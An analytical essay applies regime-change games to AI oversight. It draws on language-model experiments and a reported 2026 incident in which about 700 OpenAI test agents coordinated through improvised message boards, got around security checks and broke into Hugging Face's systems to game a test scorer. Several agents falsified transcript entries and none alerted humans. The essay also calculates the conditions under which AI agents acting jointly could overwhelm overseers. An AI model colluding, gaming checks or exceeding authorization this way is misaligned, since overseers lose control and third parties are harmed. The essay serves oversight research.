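Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying pays 2 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. If a Q-learner has an accurate estimate of 1.6 and a learning rate of 0.1, it takes five failures in a row to bring the estimate below 1, the certain payoff from redeeming. This is unlikely in any given five rounds, but it will happen eventually in a long training run. The investor then redeems, which lowers the payoff for those who stay. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", a term Jerker Denrell and James March introduced in 2001 to describe how learners avoid an action after a bad experience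 and so never find out that it was usually good.

Anand and colleagues checked this explanation by reducing the loss from failure while keeping the average return the same. When investors who stayed received 0.75 instead of nothing after a failure, the θ at which the Q-learners switched to staying fell by about 0.2.

The same effect makes learners more likely to redeem from a fund but less likely to attack a currency, because redeeming and not attacking are the safe actions. In an oversight game where failed deviations led to severe losses, Q-learners might therefore become more cautious than their average payoffs justified. The language model in the fund experiment would not, because it compared average payoffs and learned nothing between games. Developers build most current AI agents on language models but also train them by reward, so neither type of agent in this experiment fully represents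 them.

### Runs in games without a global-game structure

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, placed seven language models in three financial games called FRAIL. These are not global games, because the agents do not receive noisy private signals of a fixed strength, and they act over several rounds in which their choices change the bank's or borrower's finances. Each agent sees its own position and the previous round's public accounts. The researchers assigned the agents their financial payoffs and did not tell them to cause a failure.

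In the first game, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. In the second, eight lenders decide whether to demand repayment when their loans fall due. In the third, a project needs 14 of 15 possible backers before a deadline and refunds their money if it doesn't get them. Every agent in a session ran on the same model, and each model played each version five times. The table gives the number of successes out of 35 under four sets of rules:

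| Rules | Bank survived | Borrower paid all debts | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication or agreements | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Bank, borrower or founder pays for binding promises | 19 | 18 | 34 |
| Bank, borrower or founder asks for unpaid promises | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| Participants form their own coalition | 26 | 20 | 30 |

Without agreements, 77% of the banks and 83% of the borrowers failed. Fu and colleagues chose financial conditions under which both failure and survival were possible, so these percentages do not measure how often AI agents would cause runs in practice. When they tried more favourable conditions with four of the models, the bank still survived in only 3 of 20 sessions.

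The design may also have increased the number of runs because the agents reported a probability of withdrawing instead of choosing directly, and the computer then drew the action at random. A depositor who reports a 5% probability in each of 12 rounds has a 46% chance of withdrawing at least once. Slight doubts could lead to real withdrawals, which weakened the bank and gave the other depositors reason for stronger doubts.

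The models differed greatly, but none was stable in every game. The DeepSeek agents saved the bank in all five sessions without agreements and let the borrower default in all five. Claude Sonnet's agents lost the bank in all five sessions, while the borrower survived in three of five. Five sessions are too few for a reliable comparison between models. A model whose agents save the bank 45% of the time would still lose it in all five sessions in about one of every 20 sets of five sessions.

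The crowdfunding game is the closest of the three to a joint deviation, because the project succeeds only if enough agents back it. The agents launched the project in 77% of the sessions without communicating. But a backer of a failed project gets its money back, while an agent that takes part in a failed attack loses c. So the result probably overstates how easily the same agents would coordinate on something dangerous.

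Sessions succeeded more often when many agents made promises early. When agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of sessions succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. This is only a correlation, because agents that were already likely to cooperate may have committed sooner. The computer also enforced the promises, including a notice period for leaving a coalition, whereas AI systems planning an unauthorised deviation would normally have no such enforcer.

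Fu and colleagues cite Ruaño and Rajan's *Social contagion and bank runs* (2026), which uses language models as depositors to study how withdrawals spread through social contagion.

### What false reports did to cooperation

In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of up to five language-model agents played a repeated stag hunt, and the experimenters falsified some of the agents' reports. This is not a global game either, because all the agents knew the payoffs and the number needed for success. The prompt assigned the payoffs but also told the agents to help the group coordinate, so they were not simply pursuing their own gain.

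In the main version, agents that chose Stag each earned 4 points if at least three of the five agents chose it, and nothing otherwise. Choosing Hare always earned 2 points. The agents chose in turn and could see earlier agents' reports. For some agents, the program secretly reversed both the reported choice and the choice that counted, and wrote a reason to match.

The group succeeded in 97% of rounds when the program reversed one of the five agents' choices, but in only 12% when it reversed four. When Liu and colleagues counted the original choices instead, the group would still have succeeded in 78% of the rounds with four reversals, so most of the drop came directly from the reversals. For example, if all five agents chose Stag and the program reversed four of them, only one Stag remained and the hunt failed.

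The agents were more likely to choose Stag when a larger share of the earlier reports had said Stag. Liu and colleagues compared 2,852 decisions with simple cutoff rules based on those reports. In the five-player version, for example, an agent following such a rule chooses Stag if the estimated chance that each other agent will choose it is at least about 39%. The rules matched between 83% and 85% of the decisions, but only about 62% of those made by the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

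These matches do not show that the agents calculated a cutoff, and the five-player version had no comparison group without reversals. The experiment also had no condition in which reports were falsified but the real choices were left alone, so it cannot show how much deception alone would disrupt a group of agents trying to act together.

### When an agent's choice is evidence about the others

The standard model assumes that an agent's own choice does not affect its estimate of what the others will do. That assumption fails if a language model playing against copies of itself takes the evidential view described earlier and treats its own decision to attack as a sign that the copies will attack too.

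When c = 0.6, each of the two AI systems that can escape only together needs at least a 60% chance that the other will attack, so it abstains if it thinks the chance is even. Now suppose it thinks the two are similar enough that there is a 20% probability the other will make the same choice as itself, whatever that is, and otherwise an even chance of either choice. If it attacks, the probability that the other attacks is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, which is just enough to remove its reason to abstain.

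The effect on a large group can be calculated in the same way. Suppose each agent believes that a share s of the others will do whatever it does, and that the rest will follow their own signals. Abstaining still pays 0, so only the prospects of an attack change. When the private errors are very small, the critical strength becomes

θ* = 1 − c(1 − s)

This is the same formula as for a well-informed block of size s, so with c = 0.6 and s = 0.3 the critical strength again rises from 0.40 to 0.58. In the running example, where the errors are larger, it rises to about 0.54. If the company's overseers can contain 500 of the 1,000 agents, about 708 deviate instead of 105, and oversight fails.

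The agents' belief that they are similar has this effect even if it is wrong. The calculation of 708 deviations assumes that their private errors are in fact independent and that no agent copies another. The belief alone is enough to make them attack at higher signals, and the attack succeeds because they all hold it.

Whether copies of a language model make the same choice is a separate question from whether they reason like this when they decide to attack. In the fund game with a known θ, 30 copies of one model with the same prompt split between redeeming and staying, so a copy that treated its own decision as a reliable guide to the others' would often have been mistaken. None of the types of belief that Anand and colleagues identified in this game was an expectation that the others would choose as the agent itself did. But the agents were not told that the other investors were copies,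 and an agent that knew they were might have reasoned differently.

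## AI agents observed acting together without authorization

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. Nobody had told these agents to attack anything outside their test, whereas researchers chose the agents' payoffs or goals in the studies described in the previous section.

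On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the case, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the METR report. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

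### How the attack grew

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit a given weakness in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July. Their instructions allowed them to use only the given weakness, but some tasks could not be solved that way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

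On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in a software service that all the agents used. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on this improvised message board. Many had different tasks but shared the aim of making the automatic scorer pass them. METR judges that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

Early on 11 July, one agent gained access to data on Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed that the method worked. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. At about 01:30 the next morning, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

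OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, although it had seen earlier signs of trouble. After a monitoring alert on 27 June, its staff found agents in an earlier ExploitGym run using the same service as a message board, and the staff on duty let the run continue. OpenAI replaced the service on 6 July, which erased the old messages, but agents built a new board within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

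### Who joined, and who did not

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them took part. Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined quickly. Overall, 700 of the 1,200 agents joined (58%), but many of the 1,200 were not active at the time.

These 533 agents were not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. According to OpenAI, agents were more likely to use the board when they had harder tasks and more room to reason. The 90% participation rate therefore applies only to agents that were already breaking the rules together.

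About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Sol accounted for about 10% of the agents that used the board, so its agents seem to have been about half as likely to join the attack. The reports don't establish whether the difference came from the model itself or from something else, such as when its agents were running.

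METR also had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
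| Resetting the software in their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI gives a slightly different account, in which the agents were looking for solutions to copy. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test.

At most about 50 of the 533 agents did not join the attack, and the reports do not specify how many of these refused and how many were busy with something else. METR describes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued the attack. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, even though many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

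### What the agents expected to happen

METR ran twelve automated searches of the transcripts, but none measured how likely the agents thought they were to be stopped, the belief that matters most in the regime-change game.

The searches show that the agents often discussed how to get past automatic security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. They rarely wrote about people detecting them. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none of the agents did.

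The agents were more concerned about failing the test. They had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that cheated. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the correct answers, which they had already worked out how to produce.

This is a real example of many agents sharing a mistaken belief about their overseers, although these agents also reinforced the belief by talking to one another. In the regime game, agents who overestimate the regime's strength are less likely to attack, but these agents overestimated the scorer and instead looked for a more ambitious way to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face. A check that agents expect to be strict may deter one kind of deviation and encourage another.

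Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but might produce useful information for the others. The basic model would not predict this. Coordinators often recruited agents that had little time left or believed they had already disqualified themselves, so the sacrifice was sometimes small. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then decided that its chance of passing was probably close to zero anyway.

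### How well the regime game fits

The agents deviated from their instructions, and far more of them joined the attack once others had succeeded. In other respects, the attack differed from a global game of regime change.

The agents' information was not private, since any agent reading the board could learn that the method worked, see that others were joining and change its plans. Public signals and observed preparations can each restore multiple equilibria, so there may have been no single critical strength.

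One agent made the first breach and the others then extended it, so success did not depend on a minimum number of agents acting at once. METR believes the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, so the additional agents probably did make the attack more productive. They did so by contributing work and information, whereas attackers in the regime game succeed by exceeding the defenders' capacity.

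The gains also differed, because agents that did not attack could benefit too. Agents posted their discoveries on the board for everyone, so a self-interested agent could have let others do the work, but METR noticed no free-riding of this kind.

Finally, the agents were not trying to end human oversight. Their attempts to deceive the scorer resemble, on a small scale, Christiano's example of a system that takes control of how people measure its results. But a system whose goal is a passing score may have no further use for power after getting that score. The case doesn't show whether these agents would have joined an attempt to escape oversight permanently.

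The sudden rise from 20% to over 90% has several possible explanations. The agents may have joined because they expected others to, as in the regime game, or because they learned that the method worked and was worth using whatever the others did. One agent gave both kinds of reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it".

Training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels during training, and that the training process had rewarded them for it. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common over time. Agents that had learned this habit might join a group without estimating the chances of success. And because nearly all the attackers ran on the same model, they could have made similar choices without predicting one another's.

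### Why one participation rate cannot reveal a threshold

Even if the regime game did apply, the 90% would not be enough to calculate a critical strength. In the example of the company with 1,000 agents, the agents' private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If c is 0.6, the critical strength is 0.40, and 90% of the agents attack when the overseers' capacity is about 0.25. If c is 0.2, the critical strength is 0.80, and 90% attack when capacity is about 0.76. An observer who sees 90% attack and succeed cannot tell which case applies. The figure would also be 90% if each agent attacked with a probability of 90% whatever the overseers' capacity, and then there would be no threshold.

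In the model, participation is also high when nobody defends the regime. OpenAI did not intervene during the attack, and Hugging Face did not cut off access until the third day. If the agents expected no effective response, attacking was the best choice regardless of what the others did, so they had no coordination problem to solve.

### Deviation without a joint plan

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. An agent can take such an action alone, without any expectation about what other agents will do.

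If each of the company's 1,000 agents had the same 8% chance of deviating and decided independently, about 82 would deviate at any one time. Overseers who could contain 120 would almost always be safe, and persuading the agents that the others would hold back would make no difference. Only measures that changed each agent's own behaviour would reduce the number of deviating agents.

However, the counts alone cannot establish that the agents acted independently. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and cites an AISI report on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber tests. So some of the agents AISI observed may have been in contact with one another.

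### Records that could test the theory

To test the regime game, researchers would need to know what each agent believed about the overseers' response before it read the others' messages. They could look for these beliefs in the transcripts from the Hugging Face case, which contain the agents' reasoning, but they may find few because the agents rarely wrote about human detection. An agent that never estimates the overseers' capacity has no private signal in the theory's sense, and its behaviour would need another explanation.

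The order in which agents joined is easier to recover. METR reconstructed the times of their actions, with a typical error of about 12 seconds where it could check them, although a few estimates were wrong by hours. It also matched many important messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Researchers could use these records to find out whether agents joined after learning that the method worked or only after learning that many others were taking part. If learning that the method worked was usually enough, expectations about what other agents would do probably mattered less.

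The largest gap in the evidence is how agents' participation changes with the level of monitoring. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the instructions and supporting software of its coding product. But those experiments did not vary the chance of being stopped. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. METR did not check this claim, which concerns detection rather than deterrence.

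The Decoder reports that METR wants incident investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the agents' behaviour in other circumstances.

Closer monitoring gives an agent less reason to deviate, even if it ignores all the others, because it is more likely to be caught. Even a clear fall in participation under closer monitoring would therefore not prove that agents were coordinating. To isolate the effect of coordination, researchers would have to keep the monitoring the same and change what agents believe about one another, which is unlikely to happen by chance in an incident.

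The records also need checking. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

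Incident records also leave out most of the agents that did nothing wrong. OpenAI selected the transcripts mainly by searching for agents that had used the message board, so they contain little information about the tens of thousands that never did. The coup records that Baker and colleagues used have a similar gap. Estimating a threshold for AI agents would require records of agents that could have joined an attack but did not, including agents in runs where no attack took place.

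## What the models imply for overseers of AI systems

Without such records, nobody can estimate the critical strength of a real oversight system. The models can still help overseers decide what to measure and what to change, if AI systems resemble the modeled agents closely enough.

Applying these models to AI oversight is an inference. Searches of research preprints in October 2026 found no global game of AI oversight, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest formal work addresses related problems. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), one AI system chooses whether to act or ask, one human chooses whether to trust or oversee it, and the human takes over only if the system asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both players private information but still has only one AI system. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025)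 allows any finite number of players and looks for Nash equilibria. *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (2025) applies a global game to artificial agents that estimate the state from random counts, but it aims to help them coordinate.

### How much a low rate of deviation shows

Suppose again that c is 0.6 and that the company's 1,000 agents have independent errors with a standard error, σ, of 0.1. Oversight fails once capacity falls to 0.4. About 12 of the 1,000 agents deviate at a capacity of 0.6, and about 105 at 0.5. Overseers who catch 12 agents deviating could therefore lose the capacity to contain almost 200 agents before oversight failed.

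If σ is 0.01 instead, the same 12 deviations occur at a capacity of 0.42, where losing the capacity to contain 20 agents is enough. Solving the model's equations for the margin gives

θ − θ* = σ × [Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − Φ⁻¹(A)]

A given rate of deviation, A, thus reveals the margin only as a multiple of σ:

| Share deviating | Margin if σ = 0.1 | Margin if σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 100 agents | 10 agents |
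| 1.2% | 200 agents | 20 agents |
| 0.06% | 300 agents | 30 agents |

The cost c matters less here. If it were 0.2, a rate of 1.2% would imply a margin of about 3.1σ instead of 2σ.

Nobody has measured σ for real AI agents. If more capable systems estimate capacity more accurately, the margin could shrink from one generation to the next while the deviation rate stays at 1%. A rising rate is a useful warning when σ is large, but when σ is small the rate hardly rises before the collapse. Overseers can avoid this problem by measuring capacity directly, for example with a drill in which staff try to isolate several hundred agents at once. The table also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Agents that share an error may go straight from all complying to nearly all deviating.

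### What a system gains and loses

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when it would be rational for an AI system to "go rogue", or seek power in unintended ways. He considers how satisfied the system is with its best alternative to going rogue, how much it wants what success would bring, how averse it is to the steps involved, and how much it minds failing.

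These fit into the regime game if S is the value of complying, R the value of a successful attack and F the value of a failed one. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is at least

c = (S − F)/(R − F)

With S = 6, R = 10 and F = 0, c is 0.6. Overseers could lower the critical strength from 0.40 to 0.30 by raising S to 7, cutting R to about 8.6, or lowering F to about −3.3. An aversion to the steps an attack requires has the same effect if it lowers the system's payoff by 1 point whether or not the attack succeeds.

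The numbers are invented, but the formula shows that overseers can raise c without treating failed attackers more harshly. Carlsmith is "extremely wary" of using punishment as a safety tool for AI systems. If S is higher than R, attacking is never worthwhile, whatever the overseers' capacity.

These measures require overseers to know roughly what the systems value. They also matter less when power-seeking is "easy" in Carlsmith's sense, meaning very likely to succeed, because F then hardly affects the decision and the system mainly compares R with S.

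### Publishing capacity

A precise public figure for capacity can remove the single threshold, although a high enough figure leaves only the quiet equilibrium. Overseers might therefore want to publish good results and say nothing about bad ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists information design, the deliberate choice of what to reveal, among the ways to handle unequal information. It also mentions the "unravelling" argument from economics, in which agents reveal what they can prove because others would draw conclusions from their silence.

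The same argument applies to overseers. Suppose three companies have capacities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the agents know these values but not which company has which. If only the strongest company publishes, the agents expect the other two to average 0.45. The company with 0.6 then looks stronger if it publishes too, and the agents can infer that the third has 0.3. A company that expects some bad results does better to commit in advance to a coarse test, such as the pass-or-fail announcement described earlier, and publish whatever the test shows.

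### Systems with different mistakes

When all 1,000 agents share an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, oversight with a capacity of 0.5 fails about 16% of the time. Suppose the company instead uses five separately developed models, with 200 agents on each. Agents on the same model share an error, which again has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is independent of the other models' errors. Each agent also has a tiny private error.

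A calculation like the earlier ones gives a cutoff of about 0.377. At a capacity of 0.5, oversight fails only if at least three of the five models underestimate capacity badly enough, which happens about 1% of the time. Another 43% of the time, the agents on one or two models deviate and the overseers contain them. Diversity therefore gives overseers warnings that a single model usually would not.

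Using more models helps only overseers who are already strong enough. At a capacity of 0.3, two deviating models are enough to make oversight fail, and the chance of failure rises from 84% with one model to 99% with five.

AI systems from different suppliers may not make independent errors. Carlsmith expects copies of one model to be highly correlated in how well aligned they are, and thinks some correlation plausibly persists between model generations and between companies that train in similar ways. He adds that systems with different goals may have to divide the gains from a joint success. In the example with S = 6 and F = 0, if dividing the gains cuts R from 10 to 8, c rises to 0.75 and the critical strength falls to 0.25.

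### Quiet after a failed attempt

As in the repeated game, the caution that follows a failed attack can wear off if agents keep learning or capacity drifts. It may also be weak from the start. In Koh and colleagues' model, a regime under attack fails at a random time, and it fails sooner on average if it is weaker or has more attackers. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance each week of bringing down a strong regime and a 10% chance of bringing down a weak one, and both types are equally likely at first. After four weeks of attack, the chance that a surviving regime is strong has risen only from 50% to 59%.

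Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, argues that deterrence erodes unless overseers sometimes catch attackers visibly, because agents who saw others attack Hugging Face for days without consequences would come to expect less danger. Graber discusses the economist Joshua Gans's suggestion to plant decoy passwords or records that no legitimate task requires. Using a decoy alerts the defenders, and agents who know that decoys may exist have a reason to be careful.

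### One system or many

Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability" for conditions in which humanity keeps its power only because people successfully restrict what AI systems can do, because the systems choose not to seek power, or through some combination of the two. He separates cases in which one system could take power alone from cases that need several, and asks what a believable account of each would have to explain. The right-hand column adds the model that seems to fit best:

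| Case | What needs explaining | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| One system acts alone | Why it prefers the attempt, with its risks, to its best alternative | A single decision: attack if the chance of success is at least c |
| Several systems work together | Why all of them are misaligned, why they can coordinate and gain from it, and why they do not cooperate with people instead | The regime game |
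| Several systems go rogue separately | Why all of them are misaligned and act within the same period | Failure rates and shared flaws |

A system that can succeed alone does not need to predict what others will do. If each of 1,000 such systems independently has a 0.1% chance of trying, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Overseers then have to worry about the most willing system, and the systems' uncertainty about one another gives no protection.

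Timing matters most when systems deviate separately. If each of 1,000 agents deviates once a year at a random time and staff need a day to contain it, only about three are deviating at any moment. Overseers would be in danger only if something made many agents deviate at once.

Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to prevent any single AI system from gaining overwhelming power, but only with the help of other powerful AI systems. The remaining danger would then come from several systems at once, so he considers vulnerability to groups of systems much harder to avoid.

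Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI systems as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite having the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation that people do not want. A joint deviation would be collusion, and miscoordination among the AI systems protects the overseers in the regime game. Some of the remedies they list for miscoordination, such as better communication and better models of other agents, could therefore make collusion easier.

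"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" spreads the causes of a joint deviation across several of its seven risk factors. For example, it lists private information under information asymmetries, correlated failures under network effects, and sudden changes of state under destabilising dynamics. It also points out that developers test AI systems in isolation. Such tests cannot show how a system behaves when it expects others to deviate with it.

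### Systems that want something else

The regime game assumes that each system would gain from the end of oversight and that it estimates the overseers' capacity. Neither assumption seems to hold for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were trying to pass a test and rarely wrote about people stopping them.

Graber models that attack as a mean field game, in which many small players respond to the behaviour of the whole group and not to particular opponents. Each agent already has a correct answer but fears that the scorer will reject it because of how the agent obtained it. Let π be the probability an agent gives to such a check. Let ψ be the rate at which an attacker can alter the evidence against itself, and η the rate at which it expects to be caught. If the agents neither help one another nor value the group's success, attacking is worthwhile when

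π > η/(ψ + η)

An agent attacks only if it is sure enough that the scorer checks. Each public discovery of a new way into Hugging Face's systems raises ψ, which lowers the confidence required. In one version fitted to the record, the threshold starts at 91% and falls to 13.5% after six discoveries. Agents who are almost certain of the check attack from the start, agents who doubt it never attack, and the rest join as the discoveries arrive.

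The agents in this version do not respond to one another's choices. The version still matches five of the six features of the attack that Graber set out to explain, including the 32 hours when about 22% of the agents on the message board were attacking, and the steep rise that followed. It gives a final share of attackers of 83%, compared with 92% in the record.

Graber took the times of the discoveries from the record and had no data on the agents' beliefs. Several earlier versions of the model had failed. When the model made discoveries depend on the number of attackers, the timing was wrong, because a few coordinating agents and those they directed had made the discoveries. The result shows that participation can rise suddenly without agents expecting one another to join, but it does not prove that these agents had no such expectations.

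For agents like these, Graber recommends records that no agent can alter. With such records, if attacking also carries some perceived risk, no agent in the model attacks unless it is completely certain of the check. The regime game supports the same recommendation for a different reason, which is that removing the prize raises c to 1 and lowers the critical strength to 0.

If agents act from habit without estimating anything, a simple rate of deviation describes them better than either game. If they all take their estimate of capacity from the same document and know this, the game is close to one with common knowledge.

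### Systems that let others take the risk

The regime game also assumes that systems that stay out gain nothing from a successful attack. But if oversight ends for everyone, a system that complied until the last moment is free as well. Let g be the share of the prize that goes to those who stayed out. In a large group, attacking is worthwhile only if p(1 − g) is at least c, and the critical strength becomes

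θ* = 1 − c/(1 − g)

When c is 0.6, the strength of oversight below which an escape succeeds falls from 0.40 if g is 0 to 0.20 if g is 0.25, and to 0 if g is 0.4. Systems may therefore be less likely to join an escape that would free all of them than one that rewards only those that take part.

With only a few systems, each also has to consider whether its own participation will be decisive, so a threshold public-goods game is a better model. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes such a game for language models, in which the group earns nothing unless its members together contribute enough. Showing agents what others did in the past can spread free-riding or help the group reach the threshold. The paper also includes a stag hunt, in which success required every agent. No agent could leave the effort to others, and the agents coordinated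 almost regardless of what information they were shown.

Most stag-hunt experiments cannot measure this temptation. In the game Liu and colleagues used, for example, a player who stays out never earns more when the hunt succeeds than when it fails.

Graber finds another reason for agents to wait. In the basic version of the model, each additional attacker speeds up the discovery of a method that everyone can use, so attacking usually becomes less attractive as more agents attack. This is the opposite of strategic complementarity. However, METR saw no free-riding in the Hugging Face case, and systems that share a goal may count the group's gain as their own.

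### Shared decisions and open channels

If systems decide as one, or each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, overseers should plan for a single large opponent. If the systems can talk or watch one another prepare, a model of collusion fits better. Carlsmith suggests monitoring communication between systems and giving them different incentives.

A small group of systems in the right positions may also be enough for a deviation to succeed. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system assigned to monitor another approves behaviour it recognises as problematic. The share of systems taking part is then a poor guide to the outcome, because one monitor may matter more than 200 ordinary agents. The two-player game, with its threshold at c = 1/2, fits this case better.

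### Overseers who depend on AI

Models with a fixed θ leave out the possibility that the attackers supply part of the overseers' strength. Suppose that AI agents do all the containment work, and that together they could contain half of the company's agents if all of them complied. If 333 of the 1,000 deviate, the other 667 can contain only about 333. A nominal capacity of 0.5 is therefore a real capacity of about 0.33. If the critical strength is 0.40, oversight fails, and it would need a nominal capacity above 0.67 to survive.

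EleutherAI, an AI research group, has published a model of this dependence over time. It divides the AI work that builds new AI systems into cooperative and uncooperative, and each kind tends to reproduce itself. Some cooperative work also produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative systems find and fix problems, while uncooperative systems develop ways to avoid detection.

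For example, suppose uncooperative work makes up 5% of the total, 5% of cooperative work leaks, and developers have fixed 30% of the known and unknown problems. If we ignore human work, uncooperative work makes up about 0.7 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05), or 7%, of new production, so its share of the total grows. If developers had fixed 60%, it would make up about 4% of new production, and its share of the total would shrink.

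With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. Halving the leakage, roughly tripling the monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast would each bring the share below 10%. Even extremely fast repairs would leave about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not found.

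The uncooperative share usually changes smoothly in this model, with no tipping point, although a sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. Observed misbehaviour gives some warning. The uncooperative share stays low in 35% of EleutherAI's simulated futures. It stays low in 60% of the futures where observed misbehaviour is no higher than it is today at the point when AI systems contribute as much to AI development as people do, and in 29% of the others. But a clean record never guarantees safety, because every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same.

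EleutherAI bases many of its estimates on weak evidence. It also assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. If only a tenth does, the share settles at about 1.5%.

Overseers can combine the two models, because EleutherAI's model describes how many systems are uncooperative and the regime game describes whether they would act at the same time. If only a share u of the systems would ever consider attacking, and they know this, the critical strength is u(1 − c). With c = 0.6, it is 0.10 when u is 25% and 0.04 when u is 10%. Finding and fixing uncooperative systems therefore protects overseers even if the overseers' capacity to contain an attack stays the same.

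### For and against the regime game

The best reason to use the regime game is that AI systems might coordinate without communicating. Carlsmith notes that they could do so by anticipating one another's behaviour, and he says any account of a joint takeover should explain how they coordinate. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a danger, and EleutherAI's model leaves out what systems expect of one another. The regime game gives conditions under which anticipation is enough for coordination. It also identifies changes that could affect coordination but wouldn't show up in a count of misaligned systems, such as a precise public report or a move to a single supplier. When researchers gave private signals to copies of at least one language model, the copies behaved much as the theory predicts.

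The case against it is that nobody has shown that AI agents play this game outside an experiment. The Hugging Face attack fits the game poorly, and Graber can reproduce most of the participation pattern without any interaction between the agents. The numbers also depend heavily on assumptions about the systems. With c at 0.6, the critical strength is 0.04 if a tenth of the systems would consider attacking and 1 if all of them act on one decision.

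A company can therefore use the model to choose between measures, but not to calculate how many agents it must be able to contain. It can be more confident in measures that also help in other models, such as making records impossible to alter, which helps in both Graber's model and the regime game. Publishing its exact capacity to contain agents is riskier, because the effect depends on what the agents already know and which equilibrium they expect.
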